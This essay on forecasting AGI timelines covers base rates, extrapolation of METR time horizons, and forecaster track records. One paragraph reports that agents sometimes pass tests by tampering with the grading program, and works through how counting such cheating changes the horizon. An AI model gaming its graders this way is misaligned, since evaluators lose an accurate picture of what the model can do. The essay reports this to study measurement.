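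The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 exceeded a hundred years. Many of the 88 were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear. Only 14 were both large and clear, and they came from just ten events. That is about 0.001 per trend per year, or a 0.3% chance that an average trend has one within three years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

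A forecaster should also decide whether she is asking about a jump in one particular trend or in any of many. If the trends were independent, someone who watched 38 such trends for three years would have roughly an 11% chance of seeing at least one large, clear jump. Following AI news is somewhat like watching many trends at once, because news reports cover whichever measure has just moved.

A technology can jump on some measure without changing the world much. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten events behind the large, clear jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was also an enormous jump, at least for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and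 a ship would have been faster for anything over 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

Great changes can also happen without a jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and none in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made 2012 a landmark for deep learning, wasn't a discontinuity by their measure either, though they had only two earlier years of results for comparison. On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the trends they studied. So the 0.3% is a poor base rate for transformative AI, which could arrive through steady progress if it is fast enough.

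General-purpose technologies such as electricity spread slowly, which is a reason to give transformative AI a lower probability over three years. It is little reason to lower the probability of a SAR, since an AI company could have one before any factory changed how it operates.

### Who chooses the class

Sceptics often use another reference class, past predictions of upheaval. Most of these failed, including some by AI researchers. But it is hard to calculate a base rate from them because nobody can say which predictions to count. Including every doomsday preacher would lower the success rate, and including only specialists with data would probably raise it. People also tend to forget the confident predictions that nothing would change.

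Critics see this freedom to choose a comparison as the main problem with the outside view. Someone who thinks of AI as one more technology will compare it to electricity, while someone who thinks of it as a new intelligent species will compare it to the appearance of humans. Each can then present a prior opinion as a statistic. People can also select data to fit their opinions. In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader argues that nuclear weapons were a less sudden development than people think, and another then objects to choosing the time window and the measure to fit a narrative.

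In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recommended that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they actually mean. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had since heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, adjusting a number by gut feeling to correct for bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and worried that people trusted the other methods because of reference-class forecasting's good reputation.

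Kokotajlo also quotes someone who argues that we have to rely on the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs. He seems right, because the official with a database of rail projects can trust her correction much more than anyone can trust an estimate based on two changes in economic growth.

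Kokotajlo still uses reference classes, so he and his critics disagree less than his essay's title suggests. One reviewer says that remembering to take the outside view has often improved their predictions, and would rather ask people what they mean by the phrase than ban it. Another reader thinks it is useful to distinguish pattern-based from mechanism-based reasoning, but agrees that calling Hanson's growth model an "outside view" makes the argument sound stronger than it is.

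The best reason to use a rough base rate is that it shows how strong the evidence behind a vivid story needs to be. Suppose someone reads a scenario and comes away with a 60% chance of superhuman AI within three years. If she started at 2%, she needs evidence that is over 70 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If she started at 17%, evidence about seven or eight times as probable would be enough. She may have such evidence, but a well-written scenario alone doesn't provide it.

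### The limit of "nothing ever happens"

A forecaster who starts from a low base rate can easily end up assuming that nothing ever happens. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a story about a security guard, which Mowshowitz repeats in his reply, *Rock is Strong*. The guard works in a dull building that robbers might target once in a decade or two. Whenever he hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right almost every time, but there is no reason to employ him because he would miss a real robbery.

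The guard was wrong to go from "very rarely" to "never", but ordinary scoring may not expose the mistake for years. If an event has a 2% chance each time, a forecaster who always says 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196, only slightly better than the 0.0200 expected for one who always says zero. The forecaster who says zero also sounds more decisive, and an employer might well promote him.

Agreement among such forecasters can mislead other people too. If five experts dismiss a warning only because such warnings are usually wrong, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the base rate. A listener who assumes that each expert investigated the warning separately will be far too confident that it is wrong.

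### Three classes and a range

To guard against picking a reference class because it gives the answer she wants, a forecaster can choose three and write them down before she calculates their base rates. At least one should be a class that someone who disagrees with her would pick. Suppose she wants a starting probability for TED-AI by the end of 2029.

| Reference class | Chance over three years | What she has to accept |
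|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 0.8% | In 1956, AGI was likely to take centuries |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 2% | Two past cases are enough to go on |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 17% | Earlier failures don't count, and success in the first year was as likely as not |

Her starting range is about 1% to 17%. The average is around 7% and the median is 2%, and she has no good reason to prefer either, so she should keep the range. She might reasonably give less weight to the 17%, because few people in 2013 would have given TED-AI a 50% chance.

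If all three classes had given rates below 1%, she would have had more reason to demand strong evidence before saying 30%. As it is, they rule out little except near-certainty in either direction, and good enough evidence could justify even that. Like Davidson's recluse, she also hasn't learned anything yet about what AI systems can do.

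## Extrapolating current trends

The most popular way to add evidence about AI systems themselves is to use their *time horizon*. This is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's estimates, which start with models from 2019, have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to see when it would reach a given length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, but reports that the AI Futures Project has called this the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

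### How METR measures it

The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts by timing people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. When it has no reliable timings, METR may use an expert's estimate.

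An AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8, which works out as H divided by 4^(1/k).

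In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be 1.

Task length is a sensible measure because AI agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take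 an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every D days, the wait until it reaches a target is

wait = D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Starting from 16 hours, a work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away.

The dates then depend on D. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The table counts from the middle of March 2026.

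| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year | Implied horizon in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | 136 hours |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | 76 hours |
| 207 days (nearly 7 months) | February 2028 | February 2030 | 40 hours |

The last column can already be tested. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means at a 50% success rate, his estimate is closest to the slowest row. But he converted scores on Anthropic's own capability index into hours, so his estimate isn't a new measurement.

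METR published a newer chart on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks far longer than those in the old suite and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any repeat of the calculation should start from the latest horizon on that chart instead of 16 hours.

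An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time, or three to seven months. Changing the doubling time from 89 to 207 days delays the work-year horizon by 27 months, because the extra time accumulates over seven doublings.

The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the results depend on the human timings. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of growth at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

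The forecast depends on which tasks and years METR uses to estimate how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. For the period since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 with its new ones. That difference alone moves the projected date for AI completing work-year-long tasks by nearly eight months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Forecasting from the latest figure assumes that the speed-up will last.

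*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how an experienced forecaster turned the trend into a range. In January 2026, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

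Other forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. *Think Fast*, a study of tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes within months of that cutoff.

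### Where the line could mislead

The task suite used for the March figure had very few long tasks, and for many of those, how long humans take was guessed rather than measured. METR considers measurements above 16 hours with that suite unreliable. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three and a half doublings.

Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, though difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another easy stretch, or an unusually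 hard one, among month-long tasks.

Someone who needs reliable AI has to wait longer. If k stays at 1, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length two doublings later, which is six to fourteen months for the doubling times in the table. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the same curve gives a 95% horizon of 51 minutes and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could distort them.

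The success rate AI needs depends on how it is used. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the threshold for autonomous commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, but describes 50% as transformative for research in which a person checks the output and keeps only what works. AI companies can check output this way in their own research, which is one reason a SAR could arrive before most businesses trust AI with their customers.

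The scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that grades it. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose, again with k at 1, that an agent passes 50 of 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, but cheats in 15 of those 50. Counting all the passes gives a horizon of 16 hours. If reviewers count the cheating as failure, the success rate is 35% and the horizon falls to about 8.6 hours. If they leave those runs out, the horizon is about 11 hours.

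The most serious objection is that the tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people, half-remembered conversations and results that no program can grade. When METR assessed AI systems' work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, it found that their performance dropped substantially. It also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

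AI companies have begun to publish data on messier work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

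Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those numbers, with three and six hours as the midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles roughly every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The calculation is crude because each curve is fitted to two points, both far from the 80% level, but it suggests that agents are learning to finish many longer tasks while still failing at plenty of short ones.

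Naam reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world. This is a fair criticism of reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of a colleague's work, but a weaker argument against extrapolating past horizons at 50% success to forecast future ones at the same success rate.

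Research also requires judgment, which is harder to train because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good one. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that judgment lags behind coding and is improving. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

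### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure helps because METR's tasks might be unusual. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The points have no natural unit, so a forecaster can't tell from the score alone what a model that scores 170 could do.

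Epoch builds such an index by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. In its related index for mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can therefore be comparable even if they took partly different tests.

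Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would be four doublings in under 14 months, or one every three and a half months. People use the rule to guess the horizons of models that METR hasn't tested, but all the problems with METR's tasks also affect these guesses.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than measuring how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to.

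Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

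Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. This is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating several years ahead. One of the eight curves, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date, while straight lines never do, and past data may not show which fits better until shortly before their forecasts diverge.

### Why growth might speed up or slow down

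Those who expect faster growth argue that AI is starting to do AI research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of better AI, less than a year away. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models stronger than any the public can test. Charts of public models could therefore miss the acceleration.

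A small feedback effect changes the forecast substantially. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a work-year in July 2028. If each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is December 2027, and if each takes 10% longer, it is May 2029. Doublings that keep getting shorter at this rate would give an infinite horizon in July 2029, so that assumption should not be extrapolated indefinitely.

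Naam doubts that AI caused most of the recent speed-up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, progress will stay fast only while companies can keep raising their spending at that pace.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown, based on computing power. Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and the author expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The fast growth relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply it quickly by shifting resources. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast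 as the company's total computing power. The author's median forecast for AGI is still three years away, so expecting a slowdown is compatible with short timelines.

Electricity could limit total computing capacity, because companies can order chips faster than utilities can build power stations and transmission lines. Some people argue that data could also be a limit, because good human writing is finite and reinforcement learning replaces it only where somebody can supply tasks with checkable answers. Others expect models to generate much of the missing data themselves, which has worked best in mathematics and programming.

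Another argument concerns continual learning. Employees usually learn from their mistakes, while current models mostly start each job without the lessons of the last one. METR compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Those who consider continual learning the main obstacle think AI will keep working like a new hire, however long its horizon on self-contained tasks. But a research breakthrough could remove this obstacle within months, whereas a shortage of power stations would take longer to fix.

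### From capability to economic effect

An AI time horizon of one work-year wouldn't by itself change anyone's job, because companies would still have to put the AI to use. A capability that looks impressive in a test may also save them little at first.

One reason is that people have to check the output. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, as in OpenAI's October figures. If a person needs 45 minutes to check the result and does the whole task by hand when the agent has failed, the average human time is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.4 hours, a saving of about a fifth. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain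 mistakes.

Savings also shrink when spread across an economy. Suppose that firms with 20% of all workers use AI for a quarter of their work and save 20% of the time it takes. The economy saves

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1% of its labour. If firms respond by producing more, employment may not fall at all, and an ordinary recession or boom could easily hide an effect of this size in the national statistics.

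AI use can grow quickly without a visible effect on output. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Measures of research activity also rose, but TechRadar notes that they don't establish that science is moving faster. A forecaster judging whether transformative AI is close should therefore track adoption, employment and output separately. If adoption doubles while output per hour keeps to its earlier trend, AI hasn't yet transformed the economy.

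The lag can also shorten. The same multiplication gives 36% if firms with 80% of workers use AI for three quarters of their work and cut the time that work takes by 60%. An AI that could do a whole job without supervision would also remove much of the checking and reorganising that slows adoption now.

### Turning the spread into a probability

The forecaster estimating the probability of TED-AI by the end of 2029 started with a range of 1% to 17%. The trend can't simply replace that range, because a work-year horizon on clean tasks is different from matching top experts at virtually everything. She can estimate how likely the horizon is to get that far and how likely TED-AI would be if it did, trying low, middle and high values for each.

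| By the end of 2029 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the 50% horizon reaches a work-year | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Chance of TED-AI if it does | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of TED-AI if it doesn't | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of TED-AI | 6% | 23% | 52% |

The first row is fairly high in every column because, at two of the three doubling times, the trend reaches a work-year well before the deadline, and at the slowest it misses by about two months. It stays below 90% because growth could slow further. The second row is her own judgment about how well performance on clean tasks predicts performance on messy ones, and it accounts for most of the spread. If she changes only that row in the middle column, to the high column's 60%, her answer rises from 23% to 46%. Changing only the first row, to 85%, raises it to just 26%. She should therefore spend her time on evidence about real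 work rather than on refining the doubling time.

The base rates, which averaged about 7%, provide a check on the result. To get from 7% to 23%, she has to believe that the trend is about four times as likely if TED-AI will arrive by the end of 2029 as it is otherwise. The high column requires a factor of 14. The low column is slightly below 7%, so anyone who chooses it is treating years of exponential growth as no evidence for TED-AI.

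## Weighing other people's forecasts

The 23% came mostly from the forecaster's own guess about how well success on clean tasks predicts success on messy ones. Other people have made similar guesses, some with better data and more practice, and she should take account of them. Since these guesses differ widely, it helps to know who has been right so far.

Older predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A date 20 years away is near enough to interest an audience but far enough that few people will check it. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error,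 and they agreed. The predictions are therefore a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that expertise is useless.

### The 2022 tournament

Later forecasters gave probabilities, which are easier to score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

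Both groups underestimated AI. The table scores the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred. Three are results that language models achieved on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

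| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier | Log | Experts | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 2.38 | 21.4% | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 2.63 | 25.0% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 2.60 | 24.6% | 0.58 | 1.55 |

Someone who said 50% to all four would have averaged 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score, far better than either group. (These are four outcomes that surprised people, so the scores are no guide to overall accuracy.)

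On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so their log scores differ by 1.32, the logarithm of 3.7. Readers can use such ratios to decide how much more weight to give the forecaster who did better. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet on the same event between Yudkowsky, who gave it at least 16%, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who gave it about 8%. Christiano suggested that people who had trusted them equally beforehand should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won, but give Christiano only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if Christiano won. These are the ratios of their probabilities, 16 to 8 if the event happens and 92 to 84 if it doesn't. He added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable not to update much.

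Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes would give the experts 65 times the superforecasters' weight. This is far too much, because the questions aren't independent. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four for the same reason.

The experts' advantage also disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology rather than greater forecasting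 skill.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm, but not the trend algorithm. A forecaster should therefore be wary of replacing a trend with the opinion of a single expert, even an impressive one.

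### The expert panel

The tournament collected its forecasts once, in 2022. The Institute has since set up the standing panel that produced the 2050 date for AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the Institute surveys the panel every month. Its members are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. They give numerical forecasts and can explain their reasons. Repeating the survey can show who changes their mind and, eventually, whose forecasts were best.

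The panel's questions have become broader over time. The eighth wave covered AGI dates and METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave, which asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, losses from cybercrime, democratic decline in the largest economies, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Most of these questions will take much longer to resolve than questions about a benchmark.

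Early results on benchmarks resemble those from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey wave of November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

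GPT-5.2's score of 33% means that it solved five problems, because the set had only 15. A few lucky solutions can change a score on such a small set a lot, so the result is weaker evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks than it seems. One reader pointed out that the four best models before it had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. The experts' forecasts were still much too low.

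The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The panel's experts and superforecasters generally give similar forecasts, but when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

### Who did best up to October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He joined the panel in August 2025, so readers can compare some of his forecasts directly with those of other members.

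| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025, by his count |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
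| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 53% doesn't match the Institute's 33%, but the forecasts were too low on either figure.

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

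He blames his misses on two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. But a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to about 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure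 fantasy".

People who already followed AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people gave around the start of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (they predicted 62% and the result was 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% against 81%). But they were much too low on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they predicted would be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

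*AI 2027* makes specific claims about dates, so its authors can compare the pace of events with their scenario. Todd cites an update from the AI Futures Project for his estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. If that ratio held, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. But events in the scenario speed up once AI does much of the research, so the record so far is weak evidence about its most dramatic predictions. The scenario also underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting the figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. These are good results for such an extreme scenario, though its authors are assessing their own work and have to judge what counts as being on pace.

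Sceptics did well on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Only about 0.6% did. The GDP result gives little reason to trust the sceptics more than Todd, who also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

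### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

There is little evidence that the forecaster with the best recent scores also has the most reliable AGI date. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Four months of discussion, during which participants had incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either side's views.

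Epoch AI found something similar over one year. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it to take longer. One reason is that a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project trusts them more, and benchmark scores alone can't settle their disagreement.

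The questions may also be unrepresentative. About half of the AI Digest's survey was about benchmarks related to AI research. No question covered how well AI would handle an awkward client or take over a project from a colleague who had left. Survey writers need questions with clear answers, and AI improves fastest on tasks that have clear answers.

The people scoring these forecasts have a stake in the results. Todd published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now reports that most people's forecasts were too slow. Epoch wrote its analysis with the AI Futures Project, whose views the survey was partly designed to test. These connections don't make the numbers wrong, but someone else might have chosen different questions.

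Still, a bad record should count against a forecast when the misses concern a belief that the forecast depends on. Suppose two sceptics expect AGI in 2060, one because they think models will soon stop improving and the other because they think companies will struggle to use models for real work. The results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench seriously weaken the first sceptic's forecast but hardly affect the second's, although the revenue figures might weaken that one.

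The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a reader who trusts them equally gets 5%. If she gives the experts 3.7 times as much weight because of their track record on the Olympiad question, she gets 7.3%. Even with 65 times the weight, she gets only 8.9%, because a weighted average of these forecasts can't exceed 9%. Both forecasts are from 2022, so finding newer ones would be more useful than perfecting the weights.

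### Incentives and selection

Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near, but they also see models before anyone else does. Sarma and colleagues note that most evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research comes from researchers at these companies, who have incentives to emphasise it. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. (Their own review discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under human direction.)

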